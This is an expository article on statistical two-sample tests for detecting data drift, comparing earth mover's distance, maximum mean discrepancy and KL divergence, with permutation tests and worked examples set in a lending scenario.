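# Earth mover's distance, maximum mean discrepancy and KL divergence as tests for shifts in multivariate data

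## The two-sample question and the three distances

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians have worked on such tests for about a century. People who run machine-learning models now use them too, because they train a model on data from one period and then apply it to data from another, and the data may have changed in between.

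Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default. It built the model on last year's applications, each a record of about a hundred numbers, such as income, age, outstanding debt and months at the current address. This week 5,000 new applications came in. Loans take many months to go bad, so the lender can't yet check the model's predictions for these applicants. But it can compare their records (the current sample) with 5,000 of last year's (the reference sample). P is the distribution the reference sample comes from, Q is the distribution the current sample comes from, d is the number of variables in a record, and n is the number of records in each sample.

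Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model receives or produces. In *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022) give a data stream a distribution p(t) at each time t, and define drift as p(t) differing between at least two times. In the simplest case, the distribution changes once, abruptly, from P to Q.

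A test on the records alone can find only some kinds of drift. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, split the joint distribution of a record x and its outcome y into P(x) and P(y|x). If a recession makes the same sort of applicant more likely to default without changing who applies, P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not, and comparing two samples of x won't reveal the change, however large the samples are. They call this real drift. A change in P(x) alone is virtual drift, which can still make a model less accurate overall if applicants it always predicted poorly become more common.

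### The null hypothesis and the permutation test

The null hypothesis is P = Q. The test computes one number from the two samples, the statistic, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often the test raises an alarm when P = Q, and the tester fixes this rate in advance, usually at 5 per cent. A lender who tests every week at that rate should expect two or three false alarms a year. Power is how often the test raises an alarm when P and Q differ, and the miss rate is one minus the power.

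Researchers cannot fix a test's power, which depends on n, d, the statistic and Q, so they usually measure it by simulation. They choose a P and a Q, then repeatedly draw samples from both, run the test and count the alarms. A test can have high power against one Q and almost none against another. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference on maximum mean discrepancy, describes a Q that no test can reliably detect. This Q picks at random from a fixed list of n^2 records drawn from P. It differs from P because it puts all its mass on a finite list. Yet n draws from Q are all different records more than 60 per cent of the time, and such a sample looks exactly like n fresh draws from P. Any claim about power should therefore include the shift it concerns.

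The lender still needs a threshold, but the distribution of the statistic under P = Q depends on P, which the lender does not know. With a permutation test, the lender can set the threshold without knowing P.

1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they came. Call it T.
2. Pool the 2n records, shuffle them, label the first n "reference" and the rest "current", and compute the statistic again.
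3. Repeat step 2 M times, for instance 999.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as T. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + M). Raise an alarm if it is 0.05 or less, which for M = 999 means that at most 49 shuffles reached T.

If P = Q, the labels "reference" and "current" carry no information, so every ordering of the pooled records is equally probable. T is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 values, and it lands in the top fifty 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any P, n, d and statistic, so the same procedure can serve all three distances. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) combines shuffling with a variant of the earth mover's distance because tests of that family often lack guarantees at finite sample sizes, and shuffling provides one.

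The argument does need exchangeability, meaning that reordering the records leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent records satisfy it. If this week's applications arrived in clusters, say because one employer sent in its whole staff, shuffling breaks up the clusters and the threshold comes out too low.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations* why it is dangerous to leave the "1 +" out of the p-value. Without it, the p-value is count / M, which can equal zero and so pass any threshold, however strict. With 99 shuffles, this happens by chance 1 per cent of the time. A team that monitors 1,000 data streams would therefore get about ten false alarms per round, even if it tightened its threshold to 0.05 / 1,000 to compensate. With the "1 +", the smallest possible p-value from 99 shuffles is 0.01, and the team cannot get any alarms at that threshold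 until it runs at least 19,999 shuffles per stream.

Choosing the shuffles by hand is another mistake. Some analysts have allowed only "balanced" shuffles, which fill each new sample half from one old sample and half from the other. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, illustrate the problem with four numbers, using the sum of the first two as the statistic. Besides the original order, they allow only two reorderings, both of which swap the first pair with the second. The p-value is then 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum, which is half the time, so a test that should have a false alarm rate of one in three has a rate of one in two. Uniformly random shuffles of the whole pool avoid the problem.

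### Two distances that compare averages

Any statistic can go into step 1. The earth mover's distance (EMD, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance) treats P as a pile of earth and Q as the shape the pile has to take. It is the least average distance that the earth must travel:

EMD(P, Q) = the minimum of E|X - Y| over all ways of pairing X from P with Y from Q.

For two samples of n records each, the earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance within pairs when every reference record is matched with a different current record (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015, *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*).

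The same number has a second description, through a result known as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem:

EMD(P, Q) = the maximum of E f(X) - E f(Y) over all f with |f(x) - f(y)| ≤ |x - y|.

Here f gives each record a score, and the condition that f is "1-Lipschitz" means that the scores of two records can differ by at most the distance between the records. EMD is the largest difference in average score between the two distributions for any such f. If this week's applicants are the same as last year's except that each owes 1,000 dollars more, the score with the largest difference is the debt itself, and the EMD is 1,000 dollars.

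EMD is measured in the units of the data, so recording debt in cents instead of dollars multiplies the distance by 100. Units matter more with many variables, because |x - y| adds up differences across columns, and a gap of 1,000 dollars in income outweighs a gap of 40 years in age. Analysts usually standardise the columns first, and their choice of method can affect the test result.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the second formula with a different set of scores. In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) treat both distances as integral probability metrics, a family in which each member has its own class of functions f. For MMD, the class comes from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(-|x-y|^2 / (2 sigma^2)), is 1 for identical records and close to 0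 for records several bandwidths sigma apart. Weighted sums of these kernel functions, together with their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. MMD allows every f in the unit ball of that space, meaning every f with norm at most 1.

This choice makes the maximum easy to find. Each record x has a feature vector, namely the function k(x, ·) that gives its similarity to every possible point. The average score E f(X) is the inner product of f with the average feature vector of P, so the best f points along the difference between the two average feature vectors, and the gap it achieves is the length of that difference. Squaring the length and multiplying out gives

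MMD^2(P, Q) = E k(X, X') + E k(Y, Y') - 2 E k(X, Y),

where X' and Y' are independent second draws. In words: average similarity within P, plus average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity across. Gretton and colleagues plot the best f for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, and it is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is the higher of the two.

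A kernel is called characteristic if MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it gives an MMD of exactly zero for any two distributions with the same means, variances and covariances, even if one has much heavier tails. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD^2 also cannot exceed 2, since each within-sample average is at most 1 and the cross term is never negative.

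MMD also depends on the bandwidth, sigma. A very large sigma makes all records look alike and a very small one makes them all look different, so for distributions with ordinary densities MMD shrinks towards zero at both extremes. The commonly used median heuristic sets sigma to the median distance between pooled points. Multiplying all the data by 100 then multiplies sigma by 100 and leaves MMD unchanged, but rescaling a single column still changes it.

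### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is built differently. With p and q for the densities of P and Q,

KL(P||Q) = E log( p(X) / q(X) ), with X from P.

The log ratio for a single record measures how strongly that record favours P over Q, and KL is the average of this log ratio over records drawn from P. The formula contains no distance |x - y| between records, and KL does not change under any smooth invertible transformation of them, such as converting dollars to cents or income to log income. A change of variables multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) contains the proof for the wider family of f-divergences.

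KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose half of last year's applicants (P) owned a home and 90 per cent of this week's (Q) do. Then KL(P||Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q||P) is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), so a monitoring system has to use a chosen direction. The direction matters most when one distribution puts mass where the other has none. KL(P||Q) is infinite if the reference data include a loan type that can no longer occur, and KL(Q||P) is infinite if the current data include one that never occurred before.

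The three distances can change very differently as two distributions move apart. Suppose P sits entirely at 0 and Q sits entirely at 1, and then Q moves out to 1,000. EMD grows from 1 to 1,000. MMD^2 with sigma = 1 rises from 0.79 toward its upper limit of 2, and is already very close to 2 when Q is at 5. KL is infinite throughout. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, total variation is the only distance that belongs both to the family of EMD and MMD and to the density-ratio family of KL.

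### Three ways for a Gaussian to change

Power depends on the shift, so most simulations start from a standard Gaussian, P = N(0, I), and then change one parameter. The variables in P are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

- Mean shift: Q = N(m, I) for some non-zero vector m. The cloud of points moves and keeps its shape. Every applicant's income has gone up by the same amount, say.
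- Variance inflation: Q = N(0, s^2 I) with s above 1. The centre stays and each variable spreads out, as it might if the lender began to accept both poorer and richer customers.
- Covariance change: Q = N(0, R), where R has ones on its diagonal and some non-zero entries elsewhere. Each variable keeps its own distribution, and only the way the variables move together is new.

A change in covariance is hard to see on a dashboard that shows each variable separately. Incomes and debts may have the same histograms as last year even though the heavy debts have moved from high earners to low earners, which a lender would want to know. Hinder and colleagues point out that no method that looks at each variable separately can detect this, however it processes the results afterwards. The cloud of data points stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. If two uncorrelated variables with unit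 variance become correlated at 0.5, the variance rises to 1.5 along one diagonal and falls to 0.5 along the other, while the total stays at 2.

EMD, KL and MMD with a Gaussian kernel are all zero when P = Q and positive otherwise, so in theory each can detect all three shifts.

### The distance and the statistic

These definitions assume that P and Q are known, but the lender has only two samples. EMD(P, Q) is a fixed property of the two distributions, and a program can only compute a random estimate of it from the 2n records, which is sometimes a bad one.

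When both samples come from the same P, the true EMD is zero, but the computed EMD is positive because the records in the two samples do not coincide. Each record has to be moved some distance, and with many variables that distance is large. Plugging the observed frequencies into KL gives an infinite value, because two samples of continuous measurements share no values. A usable estimate has to reconstruct the densities or work from distances between neighbouring points, and an estimate that uses such distances can lose the invariance of KL itself. MMD has an estimate that averages exactly zero when P = Q, so it is often negative even though it estimates a squared distance.

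Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, stress that a statistic can estimate a distance accurately and still be weak at detecting whether that distance is zero. The test's power depends on how far a shift moves the statistic compared with how much the statistic varies from shuffle to shuffle. If the lender computes an EMD of 12.1, the test raises an alarm when all 999 shuffles give values between 11.98 and 12.03, but not when the values range from 11.6 to 12.5 with 12.1 somewhere in the middle.

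## Estimating the earth mover's distance from samples

When the two samples have the same size n, the estimated EMD is the cost of the best one-to-one matching between them. EMD also allows a record's mass to be split among several destinations, but with equal sample sizes, splitting never lowers the cost. A transport plan is an n by n table of the amounts moved between records, whose rows and columns each sum to 1/n. Its cost is a linear function of those amounts, so at least one corner of the set of allowed tables has the lowest cost. *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation* (Kato and Wang, 2026) cites the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, by which every corner is a one-to-one matching.

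### Matching by hand

With a single variable, the best pairing matches the two sorted samples by rank. Suppose the reference sample contains debts of 9, 1 and 4 thousand dollars, and the current sample contains debts of 3, 13 and 2 thousand. Sorting pairs 1 with 2, 4 with 3, and 9 with 13. The distances are 1, 1 and 4, so the estimated EMD is their mean, 2. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 instead would raise the total distance from 6 to 8. In general, uncrossing two crossed pairs never increases the total.

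Pairing by rank means comparing quantiles. Thorp, Peiris and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles*, use the one-dimensional distance this way to check a simulated population of galaxies against a real catalogue. They note that the distance has no universal table of thresholds, even with one variable.

In the plane there is no order to sort by. Take three reference records A, B, C and three current records U, V, W, with these distances:

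| | U = (4, 3) | V = (8, 0) | W = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| B = (4, 0) | 3 | 4 | 6.40 |
| C = (0, 3) | 4 | 8.54 | 2 |

Of the six possible pairings, A–U, B–V, C–W has the smallest total distance, 11. Its average distance, 3.67, is the estimated EMD. The other totals are 13, 13, 16.54, 18.40 and 19.95. Always choosing the shortest remaining distance does not find the best pairing here. It matches C with W (2) and then B with U (3), which leaves A with V, 8 units away, for a total of 13.

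The number of pairings is n!, which exceeds three million at n = 10, so programs use linear assignment algorithms, which find the exact optimum much faster than listing every pairing. *The broken sample problem revisited* (2025) gives the running time as order n^2 d + n^3, with the first term for computing the distances and the second for the matching. For the lender's 5,000 applications with 100 variables, n^2 d is 2.5 billion and n^3 is 125 billion. A permutation test can reuse the distances but needs a new matching for each of its 999 shuffles, or roughly 10^14 steps in total. Doubling the sample size multiplies the total by about eight.

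### Why the estimate is too high

For any P and Q, the EMD estimated from samples is on average at least as large as the true EMD. When P = Q, the true EMD is zero but the estimate is positive, so its errors don't average out as they do for a difference between two sample means. The upward bias follows from the formula for EMD as a maximum over 1-Lipschitz scores f. If f is the best score for the true P and Q, the difference between its average values on the two samples equals the true EMD on average. The estimate uses the f that maximizes this difference on those particular samples, so it is at least as large.

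Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, simulates this bias with pairs of samples from the same uniform distribution on a unit interval, square and cube, with n from 20 to 2,000. The average distance is always positive, falls as n grows and rises with the number of variables. Hung suggests this bias may have inflated an earlier finding that richer countries show less agreement between voters and politicians, since the effect appeared with seven policy issues taken jointly but not with one.

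Comparing volumes shows how large the bias is with many variables. Every current record must travel at least as far as its nearest reference record. Draw a ball of radius r around each of the n reference records in d dimensions. Together, the balls fill at most n times the volume of one ball, and that volume is proportional to r^d. To cover half of a unit cube, r must therefore be at least of order n^(-1/d). With n = 5,000, the minimum radius is 0.006 in two dimensions and 2.27 in 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a million reference records reduce it only to 2.15.

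Kato and Wang state that, for d of 3 or more and distributions inside a fixed ball, the expected error of the matching estimate is at most a constant times n^(-1/d), and that no other estimator can beat this rate over all such distributions by more than a logarithmic factor. They also find that the error for W2, the variant that averages squared distances, falls to order n^(-2/d) if d is above 4 and the true distance stays away from zero. The rate for EMD does not improve when P and Q are far apart.

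At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many records. The lender with 5,000 applications would need about 20,000 if each had two variables (slightly more, because of a logarithmic factor at d = 2), 5 million if each had ten, and 6 × 10^33 if each had a hundred. The constants can also be too large for a bound to be useful. For points in the unit cube, *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* quotes a bound of 13 √d n^(-1/d) on the expected distance between a random subset of n points and the whole pool. With d = 100 and n = 5,000 this bound is 119, which is uninformative because no two points in the cube are more than 10 apart.

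The error falls faster with sample size if the data fill fewer dimensions than they have columns. If three underlying quantities determined all hundred columns of an application through smooth functions, the records would lie on a three-dimensional surface. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover it would grow like r^(-3), and the error would fall like n^(-1/3). Independent noise in every column removes this advantage at distances smaller than the noise, because at that scale the records spread out in all hundred directions.

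### What the permutation test repairs

A permutation test prevents this bias from causing extra false alarms. Each shuffled pair of samples has the same sizes as the original pair and comes from the same pooled records, so its EMD is inflated too, which raises the threshold. Hung measured false-alarm rates between 4.4 and 5.1 per cent in three settings, one of which had 1,000 records per sample spread over 729 possible profiles.

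Other ways of handling the bias are less reliable. Several studies in Hung's field report a bootstrap interval, which they get by resampling each group with replacement. Resampling reproduces the chance difference between the two groups, so the interval can lie well above zero even when P = Q. The usual bootstrap bias correction can also give a negative distance. Another method splits the reference data in two and uses the distance between the halves as a baseline. This baseline is too high for the lender's comparison, because two halves of 2,500 records are on average farther apart than two full samples of 5,000. Hung suggests reporting the observed EMD minus the average over shuffles, with negative values set to zero, but only as a description, since the result is not an unbiased estimate of the true EMD.

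Outliers are a separate problem. If one applicant's record lies 1,000 units from all the others, it adds about 1,000/n to the estimate, both in the actual data and in every shuffle. The false-alarm rate stays correct, but the estimate depends mostly on that one record.

Power is harder to restore, because a shift may hardly change the estimate's average. For example, if matched records are already more than 2 units apart, moving one of them 0.1 at right angles to the line between them increases that distance by about 0.002. The bias alone would not reduce power, because estimates from shuffled data have the same bias. Replacing one record changes the estimate by at most the largest distance between records divided by n, so the estimate varies around its average by an amount of order n^(-1/2), whatever d is.

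In Hung's simulations with two variables, moving a uniform distribution along both axes triggers an alarm 25 per cent of the time for a shift of 0.05 and 83 per cent of the time for a shift of 0.10. With the 729 profiles, which combine six attributes at three levels each, the test has 53 per cent power when there is a slight preference for higher levels in all six attributes, and 11 per cent when the same preference is in only one.

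Setting the threshold differently would not solve this, because a limit applies to every test. *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance* (2009) proves that a test needs at least of order (Δ/ε)^(2d/3) records to detect every pair of distributions at EMD ε on a cube of side Δ. The proof places K sites on a grid and considers two distributions that may weight them differently. A test needs of order K^(2/3) records to tell the distributions apart, because the records give little information until several land on the same site. But the EMD is small even when the weights are very different, because the mass only has to move about one grid step, Δ K^(-1/d). *Distribution Testing with a Confused Collector* (2023) gives a test that matches this exponent when d is at least 3, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor exponential in d.

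Halving the detectable gap therefore takes about 100 times as many records at d = 10 and 10^20 times as many at d = 100. Testing is easier than estimating, but it is still impractical with a hundred general variables. The guarantees for permutation tests follow the same pattern. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, prove one for the EMD test. The smallest gap it covers shrinks no faster than the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from.

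These limits come from shifts that rearrange mass on a fine grid in all d dimensions. A general rise in incomes is a much simpler shift, and comparing average incomes would detect it with far fewer records. The main variants of the EMD give up some sensitivity to fine rearrangements to detect simpler shifts better, and most also take less computation.

### Smoothed and sliced distances

Entropic smoothing replaces the one-to-one pairing with a plan that splits each record's mass among several partners. The program fills a table with exp(-|x - y| / λ) for every reference record x and current record y, then alternately rescales the rows and the columns until every row and column sums to 1/n. Each pass takes about n^2 steps. A small λ gives nearly the exact pairing, while a large one spreads each record's mass almost evenly over the other sample.

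Because of the blur, even the cost of transporting a sample to itself is not zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each sample's smoothed cost to itself from the smoothed cost between the two samples. Hung notes that the correction removes the bias due to smoothing, which is separate from the bias due to sampling. As λ goes to zero, the two self-costs vanish and the Sinkhorn divergence becomes the ordinary EMD estimate, with all its sampling bias, so it needs a permutation threshold too.

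The sliced distance is the average EMD over all one-dimensional projections of the data. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* turns it into a permutation test:

1. Draw L random directions, each a vector of length 1.
2. For each direction, reduce every record to one number, its inner product with that vector, and sort the 2n pooled numbers.
3. Compute the one-dimensional EMD between the reference numbers and the current numbers, and average over the L directions.
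4. For each shuffle, relabel the sorted numbers and repeat step 3 with the same directions.

The program sorts only once per direction because shuffling changes the labels but not the numbers. With M shuffles, the test takes on the order of L × 2n × (d + log 2n + M) steps. For the lender's test with L = 5,000, that is about 6 × 10^10 steps, about two thousand times fewer than exact matching takes.

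In each direction, the sampling error is of order n^(-1/2) for any d. Projections shorten distances, however. In the example with A, B and C, the EMD is 2.67 along the horizontal axis and 1.67 along the vertical axis, compared with 3.67 in the plane. The shortening grows with d. If every record moves by a vector m, the projections of the records on a random direction move by about 0.8 |m| / √d on average, which is 8 per cent of |m| at d = 100.

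*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* also proves that the permutation test achieves the minimax separation rate. The minimax separation is the smallest gap ε for which some test with a given false-alarm rate keeps its miss rate below a chosen level against every pair of distributions at least ε apart. This gap is of order n^(-1/2) for the sliced distance raised to the power p, where p = 1 corresponds to EMD and p = 2 to squared distances. With p = 2, the guaranteed gap in the distance itself shrinks only like n^(-1/4). The result assumes that the records are independent and that both distributions lie inside a ball of radius D. L also has to grow in proportion to n, because the guaranteed gap is a constant divided by the square root of the smaller of L and n.

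The proof gives the constant explicitly, and it grows like D^p. With p = 1, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a miss rate of 20 per cent, 999 shuffles and L = n, the guarantee requires a sliced distance of about 19 D / √n, or 0.27 D for the lender's 5,000 records. But at d = 100, no two distributions inside the ball can have a sliced distance above 0.16 D, because no two points are more than 2D apart and projecting onto a random direction shrinks distances to 8 per cent of their length on average. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to the lender's data until n reaches about 15,000. The test can work at much smaller n, since the constants in such proofs are loose, though it did worse than MMD in the paper's simulation of a Gaussian mean shift.

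### Projected and neural distances

The projected distance uses the most informative directions instead of averaging over random ones. Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, choose a small number k and maximise the EMD over all projections of the data onto k orthogonal directions. In the three-point example with k = 1, the best direction is 32 degrees above the horizontal and gives an EMD of 3.14. The search starts from a guess, computes the best transport plan between the projected samples, turns the projection in the direction that increases the transport cost of that plan, and repeats. It can stop at a projection that is only locally best.

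The sampling error then falls like n^(-1/k) for k of 3 or more, apart from logarithmic factors, so the exponent does not depend on d. The number of variables still matters because a search over more directions finds larger chance differences. One term of Wang and colleagues' theoretical threshold contains the average squared length of a record, which equals d for standardised variables. They found such thresholds too conservative and used 100 shuffles instead. The test has to repeat the whole search in every shuffle, or it compares an optimised statistic with unoptimised ones. Their p-value also leaves out the "1 +".

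How much of the distance a projection loses depends on the shift. If P and Q differ only within a k-dimensional subspace, the projected distance equals the full EMD. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) cites this result for the spiked transport model. A mean shift is the simplest case, since projecting onto one direction, along m, keeps the whole distance. If the correlations among all hundred variables change, projecting onto any three directions may lose some of the distance.

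Hu and Lin's own test replaces the shuffles with a data split:

1. Put part of each sample aside.
2. On the remaining records, find the k directions with the largest projected EMD, if desired with a constraint that limits how many variables they use.
3. Train a neural network on the projected records to give a score that is as high as possible on average for the reference sample and as low as possible for the current sample. This is an approximation to the best 1-Lipschitz f.
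4. Score the records that were set aside, and divide the difference between the two average scores by its standard error.

The score function is fixed before step 4, so the new scores are independent, and if P = Q they have the same mean in both groups. The ratio is then approximately standard Gaussian, and an absolute value above 1.96 raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level. A badly trained network makes the test less powerful but does not increase the false-alarm rate.

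To avoid choosing k, Hu and Lin run steps 2 to 4 for several values, rescale the results so that they are uncorrelated, and take the largest absolute value. With five settings, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.57. The Gaussian approximation holds for any number of variables but only for large n, with an error of order n^(-1/2) up to logarithmic factors, so the test lacks the exact guarantee of a permutation test. The split also leaves fewer records for each stage. The power guarantee requires the gap in projected distance to exceed a bound that grows polynomially with d. As n grows, the slowest-shrinking term of this bound falls like n^(-1/(k+2)). With k = 2, halving the bound takes at most about 16 times as many records, ignoring logarithmic factors, whether there are ten variables or a hundred.

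## Estimating maximum mean discrepancy from samples

MMD is easier to estimate than EMD because its square, E k(X, X') + E k(Y, Y') - 2 E k(X, Y), contains only expected values, which can be estimated by averaging over the data. X and X' are independent draws, as are Y and Y', so the averages within each sample must not pair a record with itself. Let α be the average kernel value over all pairs of different reference records, β the same average for the current sample, and γ the average over all n^2 pairs with one record from each sample. The estimate of MMD^2 is α + β - 2γ, which is unbiased for any n and d.

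The 15 distances between the six records A, B, C and U, V, W from the matching example have a median of 5. With sigma = 5, the kernel is exp(-|x-y|^2 / 50). The three reference pairs have kernel values 0.726, 0.835 and 0.607, so α = 0.723. The three current pairs have 0.607, 0.670 and 0.169, so β = 0.482. The nine cross pairs average γ = 0.597, and the estimate is 0.010. Including the self-pairs, which all have kernel value 1, would raise the estimate by (1 - α)/3 + (1 - β)/3, to 0.275.

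Shuffling the records changes which pairs lie within a sample but not the 15 kernel values. Because the total of these values is fixed and the samples are the same size, the estimate depends only on the sum of the within-sample values. Six records can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The ten estimates range from -0.21 to 0.52 and average exactly zero. The actual division gives the third-largest estimate, so the p-value is 0.3.

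The lender's 10,000 pooled records form 50 million pairs, so computing the kernel values takes about 5 × 10^9 steps at d = 100. Each shuffle then requires summing 25 million stored numbers. The whole permutation test takes about 3 × 10^10 steps, several thousand times fewer than exact matching.

### An error bound without d

Gretton and colleagues prove that, for a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the estimate exceeds the true MMD^2 by more than t with probability at most exp(-t^2 n / 16) when n is even. The same bound applies to underestimates of more than t. With n = 5,000, the estimate is more than 0.098 too high at most 5 per cent of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as many records. The number of variables doesn't affect the bound, because the proof uses only the range of the kernel, and the Gaussian kernel stays between 0 and 1 in any dimension.

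Power still depends on d, because MMD^2 itself can shrink as variables are added. For example, if two standard Gaussians differ by a mean shift of total length 1 and sigma is √(2d), roughly the median distance, MMD^2 is 0.028 for d = 10, 0.0030 for d = 100 and 0.00030 for d = 1,000. The random variation of the estimate under P = Q shrinks more slowly, like 1/√d, so the shift gets harder to distinguish from chance.

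### The null distribution

The bound is also far too loose to serve as a threshold. For standard Gaussian data with d = 100, n = 5,000 and sigma = 14.1, the estimate's standard deviation under P = Q is about 0.000017, while the bound is 0.098.

The reason is degeneracy, which *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) treats as the main obstacle to a simple threshold. If P = Q, a single record has no effect on the estimate when averaged over the other records, so only the interactions between pairs of records remain. These order n^2 interactions are uncorrelated, so their average varies by order 1/n. If P and Q differ, single records do have an effect, and the variation is of order n^(-1/2).

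When P = Q, the distribution of n times the estimate approaches, as n grows, that of a sum of terms λ_l (z_l^2 - 2), where the z_l are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2. The weights λ_l depend on the kernel and on P. The distribution has a long right tail if a few weights are much larger than the rest, and is nearly Gaussian if many weights are similar. Because P is unknown, the permutation test is again the usual solution.

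For high-dimensional data, a Gaussian approximation can replace the shuffles. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, divide the estimate by a standard deviation computed from the pooled sample. They prove that this ratio approaches a standard Gaussian as n and d both grow, and that the approximation can improve with d. Their test takes about as much computation as a single evaluation of MMD, but it lacks the exact false-alarm guarantee that shuffling gives at finite n.

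### Choosing the bandwidth

Gretton and colleagues present the median heuristic as a compromise between the two extremes of sigma and leave open which sigma is best. The heuristic is useful for testing because the median of the pooled distances does not depend on which sample a record came from. It is therefore the same in every shuffle, and the false-alarm rate stays exact.

A very large sigma turns the test into a comparison of means. The kernel is then close to 1 - |x-y|^2 / (2 sigma^2), and substituting this into the formula gives MMD^2 ≈ |m|^2 / sigma^2, where m is the difference between the two means. Variances and correlations cancel out.

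A small sigma makes the estimate depend on a few unusually close pairs of records. When sigma is a quarter of the median distance, a typical pair is four bandwidths apart and has a kernel value of exp(-8), or about 0.0003. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, tested an approximation to MMD on simulated data with 768 variables and 500 records per sample. With sigma at half the median distance or more, the test detected both a mild and a severe shift every time. At a quarter of the median, its power was 6.5 per cent for the mild shift and 51.5 per cent for the severe one.

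Reddi and colleagues compared bandwidths for a mean shift of fixed size as the dimension d grew. For Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel, the median heuristic had the highest power of the bandwidths they tried. For Laplace data with the kernel exp(-|x-y| / sigma), bandwidths larger than the median did better. The median distance grows like √d, while the best sigma grows like d. If sigma is set to the median distance, MMD^2 falls exponentially with d.

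The median can also be much too large. Suppose this week's applicants round their incomes to the nearest thousand dollars and last year's did not. The typical distance between two incomes is tens of thousands of dollars, but the two densities differ only at a scale of a thousand. In one variable, a ripple of period L in the density has a weight of exp(-2 π^2 sigma^2 / L^2) in MMD^2. This weight is already about three in a billion when L equals sigma, and here L is much smaller than sigma. A lender who uses the median heuristic on income would therefore not detect the rounding.

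This is why a fixed bandwidth does badly in minimax theory. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the fixed-kernel test is optimal when the gap between P and Q is measured by MMD, but not when it is measured by the squared difference between their densities. One fix is to shrink sigma as n grows. The other is to rescale each direction in feature space by how much the data normally vary along it, which gives more weight to fine detail. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) develops a test of the second type.

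### Learning a kernel or combining several

Another approach is to pick the kernel with the highest estimated power. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives the power for large n as approximately

Φ( √n MMD^2 / τ - c / (√n τ) ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, c is the threshold for n times the estimate, and τ / √n is the estimate's standard deviation when P and Q differ. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel is the one with the largest MMD^2 / τ. A program can estimate this ratio, with a small constant added to τ for stability, and adjust sigma or even a neural network inside the kernel to increase it.

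A kernel tuned to separate the actual samples will separate them better than it separates shuffled ones, even if P = Q. The usual remedy is to split the data, as Hu and Lin do, learning the kernel on one part of the records and running the permutation test on the rest. If the lender splits the data evenly, the test has only 2,500 records per sample.

Schrab and colleagues' MMDAgg test (*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, 2021) avoids splitting the data by testing many bandwidths on all of it.

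1. Choose a set of bandwidths and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. For each bandwidth, compute the estimate on the actual data and on a set of shuffles.
3. Set each bandwidth's threshold so that a fraction u times its weight of the shuffled estimates exceeds it. Use a second set of shuffles to find the largest u for which at most 5 per cent of shuffles exceed any of the thresholds.
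4. Raise an alarm if the actual estimate exceeds its threshold at any bandwidth.

With ten equally weighted bandwidths, a plain correction for multiple tests would allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Neighbouring bandwidths give similar estimates, so u can usually be larger than that correction implies. The false-alarm guarantee holds at any sample size. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) reports that MMDAgg also has a power guarantee. Over classes of densities with limited roughness, it matches the best possible rate up to an iterated logarithm, and the user need not specify how rough the densities are. MMDAgg requires considerable extra computation. In the comparisons in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), it used two sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 steps of search for u.

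In *MMD-Fuse*, Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) merge the standardised estimates for all kernels into one number, a smooth version of their maximum. They run the permutation test on this number, so they need only one set of shuffles.

### Separating the two within-sample averages

In the six-record example, α is 0.125 above γ and β is 0.115 below it. The two gaps almost cancel, so the estimate is only 0.010, although the current records are clearly more spread out than the reference records.

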